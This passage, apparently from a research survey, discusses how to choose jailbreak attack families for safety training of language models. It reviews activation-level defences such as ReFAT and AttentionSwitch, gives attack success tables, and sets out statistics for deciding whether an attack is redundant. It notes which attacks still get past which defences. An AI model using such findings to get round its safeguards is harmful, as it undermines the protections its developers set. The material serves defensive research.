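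Over-refusal seems to depend on more than the share of refusals in the training data. In the full mixture of *WildTeaming at Scale*, a fifth of the examples were refusals, yet the model refused only 8.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest and even fewer of the harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense experiment, a model trained with just 10% refusals refused 32% of harmless requests. The two experiments used different models and tests, but they also used different harmless data. The larger WildTeaming mixture contained 100,000 harmless examples that looked like harmful requests or jailbreaks, while the past-tense experiment added general conversations. Harmless examples that resemble the attacks seem to prevent more over-refusal per example than general conversations do.

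Harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks may also improve safety. When the model was trained on harmful jailbreaks alone (middle row of the last table), 44.3% of jailbreaks from the other collection succeeded. Adding the harmless prompts lowered this to 16.0%, possibly because the model could no longer rely on how a jailbreak looks and had to attend to what the prompt asked for, which carries over better to jailbreaks that look different.

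Excessive refusal of harmless prompts is easy to miss with the wrong test. That same model, trained without harmless counterparts, refused 7.2% of harmless XSTest requests, slightly fewer than the 8.4% refused by a model with no safety data. But it refused 54.8% of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues checked their classifier on ordinary chatbot queries, so their test could have missed the same problem. Developers should include harmless examples for every attack family they add, in both training and testing. These might be harmless encoded messages for encoding attacks and ordinary history questions for past-tense attacks.

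### A worked allocation

Suppose a developer can afford 600 attacked requests and has four families: two encodings, past tense and role-play. The two encodings share a failure mode, so an example of either protects equally against both. Each attack succeeds on 80% of requests at first, and every 100 examples for a failure mode halve the success rate of the attacks that exploit it. After n examples, the rate is

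s(n) = 80% × 2^(−n/100).

These numbers are invented. Calculating the worst-case rate also requires assuming that the two encodings break the same requests and that the three failure modes are independent.

| Division of the 600 examples | Each encoding | Past tense | Role-play | Average rate | Worst-case rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80.0% | 99.2% |
| All on role-play | 80% | 80% | 1.3% | 60.3% | 96.1% |
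| 150 per family | 10% | 28.3% | 28.3% | 19.1% | 53.7% |
| 200 per failure mode | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20.0% | 48.8% |

Spending all 600 training examples on role-play wastes most of them. The first 200 lower the attack's success rate by 60 percentage points, and the remaining 400 lower it by less than 19 more.

The choice between the last two rows depends on whether the score is the average or the worst-case rate. Dividing the data equally among families gives the two encodings 300 examples in total, twice as many as each of the other failure modes. This division has a slightly better average because the average counts the encodings twice. An attacker who can try every attack gains nothing from the second encoding, so the worst-case rate is lower when each failure mode gets 200 examples. Under these assumptions, no other division has a lower worst-case rate. The best possible average is 18.9%,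 only slightly below the 19.1% from dividing the data equally among families.

To minimize the worst-case success rate, the developer should always give the next example to the failure mode with the highest remaining success rate. If the developer discovers another attack family with its own failure mode and a success rate of 10%, that family should get no examples until the other three modes have fallen to 10%. That takes 300 examples each, or 900 in total, so with a budget of 600 the new family gets none.

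Two changes to the assumptions would change the answer. If training on role-play also protected against the past tense, role-play examples would be worth more than the rule assumes. And if the model learned nothing from the first 200 examples of a failure mode, giving each mode 200 would have no effect, while putting all 600 into the encodings would lower their success rate to 5% and the average to 42.5%. The past-tense results suggest that any such delay is short for simple attacks, since 394 examples were enough to close that gap. A developer can check by training on 50, 100 and 200 examples of each family and measuring how fast its success rate falls.

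Harmless examples add to the amount of training data needed. The mixture with 5% refusals in the past-tense study had 19 ordinary conversations for every refusal, so 600 refusals would need 11,400. With the proportions in *WildTeaming at Scale*, they would need 600 harmless look-alikes and 1,800 ordinary examples. The broader mix needs look-alikes in all four styles, while training only on role-play would need them in one. If the developer has to pay people to write and check the look-alikes, the cost of harmless data may limit the number of attack families before the cost of the attacks does.

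## Defences trained on few or no attacks

The choice of training attacks would matter much less if a defence could act on something all jailbreaks have in common. Several methods attempt this by training on plain harmful requests while disturbing the model's activations to imitate the effect of a jailbreak. Researchers disagree about how far jailbreaks share a mechanism, but a developer can test such a defence without settling that question.

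### Training without the refusal signal

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, by Yu, Do and colleagues, starts with the signal that separates harmful from harmless requests inside a model. If h(x) stands for the activations of one layer at the end of request x, the refusal feature at that layer is

r = (mean of h over harmful requests) − (mean of h over harmless requests).

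The researchers found that successful prompts from all four attacks they tested on three open models moved the activations against this direction. When they reset the activations' component along this direction to its average for plain harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working. Like the steering experiments of Ball and colleagues, this result doesn't show that every attack gets past refusal in the same way.

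Their training method, ReFAT, uses no jailbreaks:

1. Every four training steps, the program recalculates r for each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because the feature shifts as the model changes.
2. It runs the model on harmful requests and, with probability p, removes the feature from the activations at every layer.
3. It updates the weights to make a refusal more likely, whether or not the feature is present.
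4. It also trains on harmless requests with helpful answers, leaving their activations alone.

If H stands for the activations at all layers and R for the refusal features, the loss is

−p E[log P(refusal | x, H − R)] − (1 − p) E[log P(refusal | x, H)] − E[log P(helpful answer | harmless request)].

A model that recognized harm only by this signal would do badly on the first term. Training therefore pushes the model to base refusals on other evidence in the request as well, so suppressing the signal should no longer be enough to prevent a refusal. Nothing is removed from the activations when people use the finished model.

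The table gives attack success rates in percent. "Refusal training" means ordinary fine-tuning on the same data with p = 0. The last column gives the rates when the tester removes the refusal feature directly.

| Model | Training | No attack | Optimized suffix | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 |
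| | Refusal training | 4.9 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 |
| | ReFAT | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| | Refusal training | 13.5 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
| | ReFAT | 5.8 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B | None | 28.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
| | Refusal training | 5.1 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 44.2 |
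| | ReFAT | 5.2 | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 18.8 |

ReFAT protects well against suffixes and PAIR without training on either, but its protection is uneven. AutoDAN still succeeds 28.5% of the time on Mistral. On Gemma, removing the refusal feature during training protects against human-written jailbreaks no better than ordinary refusal training does.

The method needs far less computation than R2D2, with about 1.5 forward passes for each one in ordinary training, compared with 2,566. It also seems to cause little over-refusal. The Llama model answered 97.6% of harmless XSTest questions, about the same as before, and the Mistral model answered 88.4%, down from 92.4%. These figures may overstate how well the models handle harmless questions, since the training data included 150 other questions from XSTest.

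Yu, Do and colleagues also argue that removing the feature approximates the worst disturbance an attacker could cause. They tested this by comparing the removal with 99 random directions per request. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most random directions probably do little, so beating them is weak evidence for the claim.

### Searching for harmful activations

Instead of relying on one direction, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, search for a damaging disturbance for each request. Latent adversarial training works like continuous adversarial training, except that it shifts the activations of deeper layers, usually four spread evenly through the network, instead of the embeddings. The tests on Llama-3-8B combined the two methods, with these success rates in percent:

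| Training | Plain | PAIR | Affirmative prefix | AutoPrompt | Suffix | Many examples plus suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Refusal training | 0.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| With latent training | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

AutoPrompt also searches for optimized strings, and the last attack fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers. Refusal training on plain requests made PAIR more successful, while latent training made it less successful.

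Refusal training worked much better against suffixes here than in the ReFAT tests on the same model. Sheshadri and colleagues used the toward and away losses of Mazeika and colleagues, whereas the ReFAT comparison only rewarded refusals. The requests and judges also differed, so the loss may not fully explain the gap. Still, how far plain requests can replace attacks seems to depend on how the model is trained on them.

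The results also look weaker in another group's tests. When Yu, Do and colleagues tested the published latent-trained Llama model, PAIR succeeded 20.7% of the time, compared with 29.9% on the undefended model. The training therefore cut PAIR's success rate by 31%, about half the 63% cut in the original tests. Sheshadri and colleagues themselves found ways to jailbreak the defended model by hand.

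### Simulating jailbreaks without examples

*Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small network to correct the model's activations during use. The harmful training data are 1,000 plain requests. To simulate jailbreaks, the method searches for 512 directions that differ from one another and cause large, consistent changes in a later layer when added to an earlier one. On average, 148 of the 512 directions made Llama-3-8B comply with a given harmful request.

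Training then alternates between finding simulated jailbreaks that the network corrects poorly and improving the network on them. The network gives each activation h a score f(h), which is higher in regions where the model refuses. During use, it moves the activation uphill 20 times:

h ← h + η∇f(h),

where η is the step size and ∇f(h) is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Training makes this slope steep around simulated jailbreaks and nearly flat around harmless requests, so that harmless requests barely move.

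The tests covered six attack families, none of them used in training, and an automated judge, StrongReject, scored how harmful the answers were. The average score fell from 14.9% to 4.0% on Llama-3-8B, from 59.7% to 5.3% on Mistral-7B and from 33.3% to 4.5% on Qwen-2.5-7B. Latent adversarial training reached 5.1%, 6.7% and 5.8% on the same models. Chen and colleagues describe their success rates as "mostly below 5%", which is true of 10 of the 18 results.

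The defence increased over-refusal. The defended models refused 17% to 23% of harmless borderline questions, compared with 2% to 7% before. Latent adversarial training caused more over-refusal, at 28% to 38%. When an attacker optimized suffixes against the defended Mistral model, the score rose from 7.1% to 12.6%, and to 15.5% when the attacker could also use the correction network, still far below the undefended model's 63.3%.

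Variety still matters when a defence is trained without attack prompts. In one comparison, when the program searched only for disturbances that made an answer begin with a fixed agreeable phrase, the simulated activations resembled fewer real attack families and the defence was weaker.

### Fifteen examples from one family

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests most directly whether the choice of attacks matters. Its defence also leaves the model's weights unchanged. It selects 20% of the attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text, and multiplies each one's output by a factor between 1/5 and 5 while the model reads the prompt. A small set of learned numbers determines each factor from what the head is processing.

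In each run, the defence learned from 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples, and only the source of the harmful ones changed. The tests used five models and nine kinds of harmful prompt, with 235 prompts of each kind. The table gives percentages averaged over the five models, some calculated from the published rates for each model. The first four columns show the share of harmful prompts rejected.

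| Harmful training examples | Human-written | Suffix | PAIR | Mean of nine | Ordinary requests answered | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57.2 | 69.5 | 48.9 | 71.2 | 99.1 | 8.6 |
| 15 plain | 94.4 | 95.6 | 93.8 | 96.44 | 98.52 | 10.32 |
| 15 human-written jailbreaks | 98.9 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 98.32 | 97.00 | 11.12 |
| 15 with optimized suffixes | 93.7 | 98.1 | 92.3 | 97.18 | 97.96 | 11.44 |
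| 5 of each | 88.7 | 97.6 | 92.3 | 96.58 | 97.68 | 10.08 |

Replacing ten of the 15 plain requests with jailbreaks raised the mean by only 0.14 percentage points. Repeating the mixed training three times gave a mean of 96.74%, so this difference could easily be chance. This is strong evidence that the two jailbreak families are redundant for this defence, as measured by the average score on these tests, because 15 plain requests with no jailbreak to learn from worked about as well as the mixture. The run with only plain requests is also the kind of control that the in-context test by Zhou and colleagues lacked.

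The defence's design may explain the result. The defence can only strengthen or weaken what existing heads do, and the refusals it trains on come from the undefended model. This limits how much it can learn about the wording of a particular attack, so it may mostly amplify a general refusal response.

The choice of training examples still had some effect. Training only on human-written jailbreaks gave the highest mean rejection rate on all five models and left 1.68% of harmful prompts unrejected, less than half the 3.56% left after training on plain requests. The mixture was the weakest of the four training sets against human-written jailbreaks, although they made up a third of its harmful examples. The DeepSeek model rejected 72.8% of these jailbreaks after training on the mixture, compared with 93.2% after training on plain requests alone. The mixture's better results against some optimized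 strings partly offset this weakness in the average.

These runs compare different ways to choose 15 harmful examples, so they don't measure the effect of adding attacks without removing other examples. With 60 harmful examples divided equally among the three sources, the DeepSeek model rejected 98.7% of human-written jailbreaks. Obidov and colleagues didn't report single-family results at that size, so it's unclear whether plain requests alone would have worked as well.

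### Why ordinary fine-tuning may differ

The single-family runs used only AttentionSwitch. After ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed set of 30 examples, the models rejected 96.1% of the harmful prompts but answered only 24.6% of ordinary harmless requests. They refused so much that almost any attack would look redundant.

Results differ for better-behaved fine-tuned models. In the ReFAT comparison, refusal training on plain requests did not change the success rate of suffix attacks on Llama. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, more than half of the jailbreaks still succeeded after training on plain harmful requests, but almost none did after training on jailbreaks as well. Fine-tuning can change any of a model's weights, so the model can learn to refuse the requests it has seen without becoming much better at recognizing disguised ones.

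Even defences that act on activations can depend heavily on the choice of attacks. Chen and colleagues trained AlphaSteer, an earlier method of this kind, on a growing list of families. These are its StrongReject scores on Mistral-7B, in percent:

| Families in training | Suffix | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.3 | 74.7 | 51.3 | 62.9 | 65.5 | 40.6 |
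| Suffix | 8.8 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 |
| Suffix, AutoDAN | 8.1 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 |
| Suffix, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | 8.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 |
| All six | 8.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

Training on suffix attacks alone gave some protection against every attack tested. Adding AutoDAN or GPTFuzz (a search that alters human-written jailbreaks) then lowered the added attack's score by at least 20 points, but lowered the score of any family not yet in training by less than three, so neither was redundant. Chen and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so an independent replication would be useful.

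### What the tests may miss

Six of the nine tests of AttentionSwitch use strings optimized by a search algorithm, so a defence that handles such strings well can have a high average score even if it is weaker against other attacks. If the six exploit the same failure mode, stopping all of them is little more informative than stopping one.

None of the four studies gives separate results for encoded requests or rare languages, which are standard examples of mismatched generalization, but there is reason to expect the defences to be weaker on them. Some suffixes that still worked against ReFAT led the model to answer in Italian or in an informal dialect of English, and the researchers suggest computing the refusal feature from more varied language. Chen and colleagues warn that their simulated activations may not reach the states that Base64 and ciphers produce. A defence that generalizes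 well from plain to disguised English can still fail on text in which the usual signs of harm never appear.

Averages also hide the worst case. On DeepSeek, PAIR got past AttentionSwitch 15% of the time when the defence was trained on plain requests. If all nine tests used the same underlying requests, at least one attack succeeded on between 15% and 59% of them, and the published averages don't allow a narrower estimate.

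Models defended with plain requests only were less robust when PAIR adapted to them. In the standard test, which apparently reused prompts written against the undefended models, their average rejection rate was 93.8%. When Obidov and colleagues ran PAIR directly against the defended models, it fell to 81.5%. They didn't repeat this for defences trained on human-written jailbreaks or suffixes, so training on those attacks could still help against an attacker who adapts.

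### When selection is worth the cost

A developer should first check whether the defence trains on jailbreak attacks. In these studies, ReFAT, latent adversarial training and the simulation method train only on plain requests, so they have no attacks to compare for redundancy, and the developer can only compare one defence with another. Redundancy becomes relevant if the developer adds attacked requests to the training data. This can be worthwhile, since *MixAT* found that paraphrases closed gaps left by continuous training.

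If the defence does use attacks, the developer should first train one version on plain requests and measure how often it fails on each attack family, including families with different failure modes and attacks that adapt to the defence. Choosing attacks well could remove at most those failures, so if they are too few to matter, selection isn't worth the effort. Otherwise, a few training runs on single families and one on a mixture will show whether the choice makes a difference. The developer should search further only if, on at least one family that matters, the results differ by more than they do between repeated runs of the same training.

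The gain needed to justify a search over attack families depends on how long each training run takes. AttentionSwitch trains on 30 examples in about 63 seconds, so the 34 runs needed to choose four families out of ten greedily would take 36 minutes, plus testing. Even the gain of about two points from human-written jailbreaks could justify a search that short. Li and colleagues report that fine-tuning on WildJailbreak takes 289 hours, and the same gain would hardly justify a second run of that length.

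## Checking a verdict that an attack is redundant

A small or noisy test can make a valuable attack look redundant, and dropping that attack would leave the model with a weakness. The developer should check the test before acting on its result.

### Too few requests

When *MixAT* added optimized suffixes to the training mixture for Zephyr-7B, the worst-case success rate fell from 15.0% to 7.5%, or from six of the 40 test requests to three. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the suffixes made no difference. With nine successes among 80 results, the probability that k of them fall on one of the two models is

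C(40, k) × C(40, 9 − k) / C(80, 9),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding this up for every split at least as uneven as six and three gives 0.48, so chance alone would produce such a gap about half the time.

That doesn't make the suffixes redundant. A 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a rise of about 7 points to a fall of about 22, so they could be useless or very valuable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 15% to 7.5%, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

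n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.075 × 0.925) / 0.075² ≈ 275

requests for each model. With 40 requests, the chance is below 20%. Even the full set of 240 from which *MixAT* took its 40 would fall short, and optimizing suffixes for 275 requests would take about a week per model at that paper's rate.

Showing that an attack is redundant takes even more data, because the developer has to rule out a difference that matters. Suppose the worst-case rate is 15% with or without the attack, and the developer will drop the attack only after ruling out a worsening of five percentage points or more. To have an 80% chance of ruling that out, with a one-sided error rate of 5%, the developer needs about 630 requests per model.

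A success rate of zero is easy to overinterpret. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses Wilson intervals because the standard approximation works badly near 0% and 100%. For a measured rate p̂ on n requests, with z = 1.96, the interval is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For zero successes in 40, the 95% confidence interval extends up to 8.8%. Zephyr with standard MIXAT training was tested with five attacks that need less compute, leaving out suffixes and human-written jailbreaks. None succeeded on any of the 40 requests, but at least one succeeded on 16 (6.7%) of the full 240. *MixAT* describes the smaller set as a good proxy for the larger one. That seems right for comparing defences that are tens of points apart, but not for deciding whether one attack adds five points.

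### Using the same requests for both models

The figure of 275 assumes that the two models are tested on different requests. Testing both on the same requests removes much of the noise, because some requests are easier to attack than others regardless of training. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents that use tools, specifies an exact McNemar test for such comparisons, with identical cases, model versions and decoding settings. The test ignores requests that have the same result on both models. If the extra training made no difference, each remaining request would be equally likely to have become safe or unsafe.

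The published Zephyr rates don't show how many requests changed in each direction. In the best case, three became safe and none became unsafe, which gives a probability of 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six changes, all in the same direction. Only six requests were vulnerable to begin with, so the suffixes would have had to fix all of them.

Pairing reduces the number of requests needed to detect the 7.5-point fall. It takes roughly 100 if none become unsafe, and about 170 if 10% become safe and 2.5% become unsafe.

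Pooling several models is another way to get more data. On the three models that *MixAT* trained both with and without suffixes, attacks succeeded in 22 of 120 cases after training without suffixes and 11 of 120 after training with them. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.06, and the confidence interval for the improvement runs from about 0 to 18 points. This is better evidence that suffixes help, but it assumes that they have a similar effect on each model. It also treats the 120 results as independent, although all three models faced the same 40 requests. Counting each request three times makes the p-value too small, while ignoring the pairing of results with and without suffixes makes it too large. Finding out which error is larger would require the results for each request. *PACE* doesn't pool attack success across benchmarks, because the benchmarks define success differently.

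### Repeating the attacks and the training

Testing more requests doesn't help if the result depends on one lucky run. *MixAT* reran its attacks three times on unchanged Zephyr models and separately trained MIXAT with three random seeds. The table gives percentages.

| Repeated step | Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a model with continuous training | PAIR success | 42.5 | 17.5 | 5.0 |
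| The same | Worst-case rate | 70.0 | 40.0 | 55.0 |
| Attacks on a MIXAT model | Worst-case rate | 12.5 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| MIXAT training | Worst-case rate | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| MIXAT training | Harmless XSTest requests answered | 88.4 | 74.0 | 62.8 |

Results varied most on the moderately robust model, where the variation between repeated runs of PAIR could have hidden a large benefit from an extra training attack. MIXAT's worst-case rate was steadier, but its over-refusal had a standard deviation of about 13 points between runs. Two single runs would therefore fairly often differ by chance as much as the Zephyr models with and without suffixes did, which affects the earlier calculation of whether suffixes are worth adding.

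The training settings matter as well. As *MixAT* varied the share of paraphrases in its standard recipe from 10% to 100%, the worst-case rate ranged from 5.0% to 22.5% with no clear trend. At a share of 60%, the model trained without suffixes had a rate of 5.0%, lower than the 7.5% of the model trained with them. A better mixture might therefore provide the same benefit as adding suffixes without the extra computation, or the 5.0% may be due to chance.

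If results vary between training runs with a standard deviation of five points, the difference between one run of each version has a standard deviation of about seven points, and testing more requests doesn't reduce it. Averaging four runs of each version halves it to 3.5 points.

Repeated results from the same prompt give less information than results from new prompts. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on randomness in jailbreak tests, uses 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each and calculates its intervals from all 5,000 results. If results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 results contain about as much information as 1,667 independent ones (5,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)), so the intervals would be too narrow. *PACE* deals with this by resampling whole tasks when several attacks share a task.

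### Errors by the judge

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of answers. One set has 400 answers, including refusals. The other has 330 answers with no refusals, and people labelled 73 of those 330 as successful jailbreaks.

The best judge, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. The judge from JailbreakBench was right 85.5% of the time on the second set, but only 64.7% of the answers it counted as successes were real ones. Mu points out that each dataset came from researchers who also proposed one of the judges. JADES led on both datasets, so that connection alone can't explain its advantage.

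If a judge catches a share s of real successes and wrongly flags a share f of failures, it turns a true rate p into a measured rate of sp + f(1 − p). The measured difference between two models is then

(s − f)(p₁ − p₂).

With s at 0.90 and f at 0.06, a true fall of 7.5 points only shrinks to a measured 6.3. False positives distort the worst-case rate more, because one is enough to count a request as unsafe. If a model refuses everything across seven tests, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of answers independently, the measured worst-case rate is 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8%. Further training could not lower that figure. The three requests that still counted as failures after *MixAT* added suffixes could be errors of this kind. With so few failures, the developer can read them all to check.

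The formula also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges on 2,746 answers, half of which people had labeled harmful. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for one Llama model to 58% for a larger Gemma model. Both figures are far below the 88.3% that Mu reports for the same judge on the first set. One likely reason is that another judge had already flagged every answer in the sample as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals.

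*A Coin Flip for Safety* didn't test defended models, but warns that judges may make more errors when a defence causes a model to produce garbled text. If training on an attack changes how the model refuses, the judge's errors may therefore hide or exaggerate the value of that training. Using several judges isn't a reliable fix, since nearly all of them made the same mistake on some kinds of request. Having people check a sample of answers from both models, without knowing which model wrote them, is safer. *Breaking the Assumptions* used three people for such a check and settled disagreements by majority vote. The sample should include answers that the judge labelled safe, or the check will find only false positives.

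### Variation between answers

Even with a perfect judge, one answer per prompt isn't enough. Angell and colleagues sampled ten answers to each attacked request, and nearly one prompt in five received both the lowest and the highest possible score. For about a quarter of prompts, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, although for most prompts all ten scores were the same. Some of the variation may come from the language model that did the scoring.

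Suppose adding an attack to training lowers the chance of a harmful answer to a prompt from 20% to 5%. If the models trained with and without the attack each answer once, both will most likely refuse, and the attack will seem to have added nothing. With ten answers from each model, the chance of at least one harmful answer falls from 89% to 40%, a difference that is much easier to detect across many prompts.

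The test should also repeat plain requests as often as attacked ones, because an attack that gets many tries may owe part of its success to repetition. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, asking unchanged requests several times appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases. The figure was 50% with a more detailed judge and 42% in an informal human review.

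### Attacks missing from the test

Zhou and colleagues keep the data used to build a defence separate from the data used to test it, which prevents a model from scoring well by memorizing prompts. But testing new requests under a familiar attack doesn't show how the model handles an unfamiliar attack. To test that, the developer has to keep whole attack families out of both training and the choice of which attacks to drop. A family used in that choice isn't a fair final test, because the developer may have picked a set of training attacks that happens to work well against it.

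An attack may not be redundant if removing it from training leaves results on the familiar tests unchanged but makes a held-out family more successful. The developer should also test several versions of each family. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* shows that success can vary substantially with settings such as the prompt template or the number of conversation rounds, so one failed version doesn't mean that training has covered the family.

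Removing attacks one at a time misses those that can replace each other, such as A and B in the invented example, where the damage from removing both was 0.47. The developer can catch these by grouping attacks that look alike in the screens or the transfer table and removing each group as a whole. For ten attacks in four groups, this takes 15 training runs before any repeats: one with the full set, ten that each leave out one attack, and four that each leave out one group. If removing a group does too much damage, at least one of its members has to stay, and runs that each keep only one member of the group show which.

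Small losses can also add up. If removing any one of five attacks loses two points, removing all five could lose ten, even if none can replace another. The developer should therefore finish by comparing the full set with the reduced set. This comparison also catches substitutes that were placed in different groups.

Attackers who adapt to the defence need a separate test. *MixAT* tested its Llama3-8B model with suffixes optimized against three Zephyr models, and none worked. Suffixes optimized against the Llama3-8B model succeeded 22.5% of the time, and adding suffixes to training lowered this to 2.5%. A developer with only the Zephyr suffixes would have measured a 0% success rate before the extra training and concluded that training on suffixes was redundant. Stored attacks are still worth running. On R2D2, PAIR prompts written against another defended model succeeded 20.0% of the time,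 compared with 7.5% when PAIR attacked R2D2 directly.

### Training use and testing use

An attack can be redundant for training but still necessary for testing. If training on Base64 also protects against a simple cipher, adding the cipher to the training set is unnecessary, but the developer still has to test with it to know that the protection remains. Leaving the cipher out of training also makes it a better test, because the model can't pass by learning to recognize that cipher.

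Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the worth of a test by how well it separates safe models from unsafe ones. If an attack succeeds with probability q₁ on an unsafe model and q₀ on a safe one, each failed attempt provides

|log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|

bits of evidence that the model is safe, where one bit doubles the odds. An attack with rates of 90% and 10% provides 3.17 bits. One with rates of 90% and 85% provides about 0.58, although it is equally good at breaking unsafe models, and one that succeeds 90% of the time on both provides none.

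The Zephyr results show that a test's worth can differ from its success rate. AutoDAN succeeded on 90% of requests against the undefended model and suffixes on 85%, but suffixes are better for testing whether a model has the protection of MIXAT or only that of paraphrase training. Suffixes succeed 12.5% of the time against MIXAT and 55.0% against paraphrase training, so by this measure each failed suffix provides 0.96 bits of evidence for MIXAT's protection. AutoDAN's rates are 0% and 2.5%, so each failure provides only 0.04 bits. The exact values are uncertain with 40 requests, and adding up bits across requests assumes that the results are roughly independent.

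The formula also shows that a clean result is weak evidence about rare failures. Kaur calculates that if none of 458 prompts produces a harmful answer, the odds that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% increase tenfold. To get the same shift between rates ten times lower, the developer needs about ten times as many prompts.

### When to repeat the check

An attack's value depends on the setting, so a verdict that it is redundant can become wrong if the model, defence, tests, scoring rule or other training attacks change. If the cipher is redundant because training also includes Base64, the verdict no longer holds once the developer removes Base64. The discovery of a new attack can also change the verdict, because training on the old attack may turn out to protect against the new one.

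Developers often quantize a finished model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, and this change is easy to overlook. *MixAT* trained a Zephyr model without quantization and tested it both with and without. The worst-case rate was 15.0% with four-bit weights and 22.5% with the original weights, while the success rate of paraphrases was 2.5% with four-bit weights and 10.0% with the original ones. Each gap is only three requests, but that is enough reason to test the version people will use.

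Repeating every training run for each release would take a lot of compute. Developers can instead test each new version against the dropped attacks, and retrain with and without an attack only if its success rate rises above a limit set in advance. These tests can miss an attack that was useful mainly because training on it protected against other families, so developers should also test each version against the held-out families.

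### A decision record

The record below is for an invented case. A developer is considering whether to drop a letter-substitution cipher from a training set that also contains Base64, role-play, past tense and paraphrases. Success rates are worst-case unless the entry names an attack.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | One 8-billion-parameter model with adversarial training; five training runs with the cipher and five without; 600 shared test requests; ten answers per prompt |
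| Threshold, set before testing | Drop the cipher only if the 95% interval for the increase in attack success stays below 3 points |
| Main result | 12.0% with the cipher in training, 12.6% without; increase of 0.6 points, interval from −1.2 to 2.4, allowing for variation between requests and between runs |
| Judge check | People confirmed 90% of a sample of flagged answers from the models trained with the cipher and 91% from the others; the rates of missed successes were also similar |
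| Held-out families | Low-resource languages: 8.0% with, 8.5% without; structured formats: 5.0% in both cases |
| Adaptive attacker, free to invent new ciphers | 9.0% with, 9.5% without |
| Group removal | 21.0% without both the cipher and Base64 |
| Verdict | Redundant for training while Base64 stays in the set; keep in the test suite |
| Reopen if | Base64 leaves the training set; the base model or defence changes; the cipher succeeds on more than 5% of requests in a release test; or a held-out family rises by more than 3 points |

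If the interval had reached 4 points, the entry under "Verdict" would be "undecided", and the cipher would stay in the training set until a larger test could show whether it was redundant.
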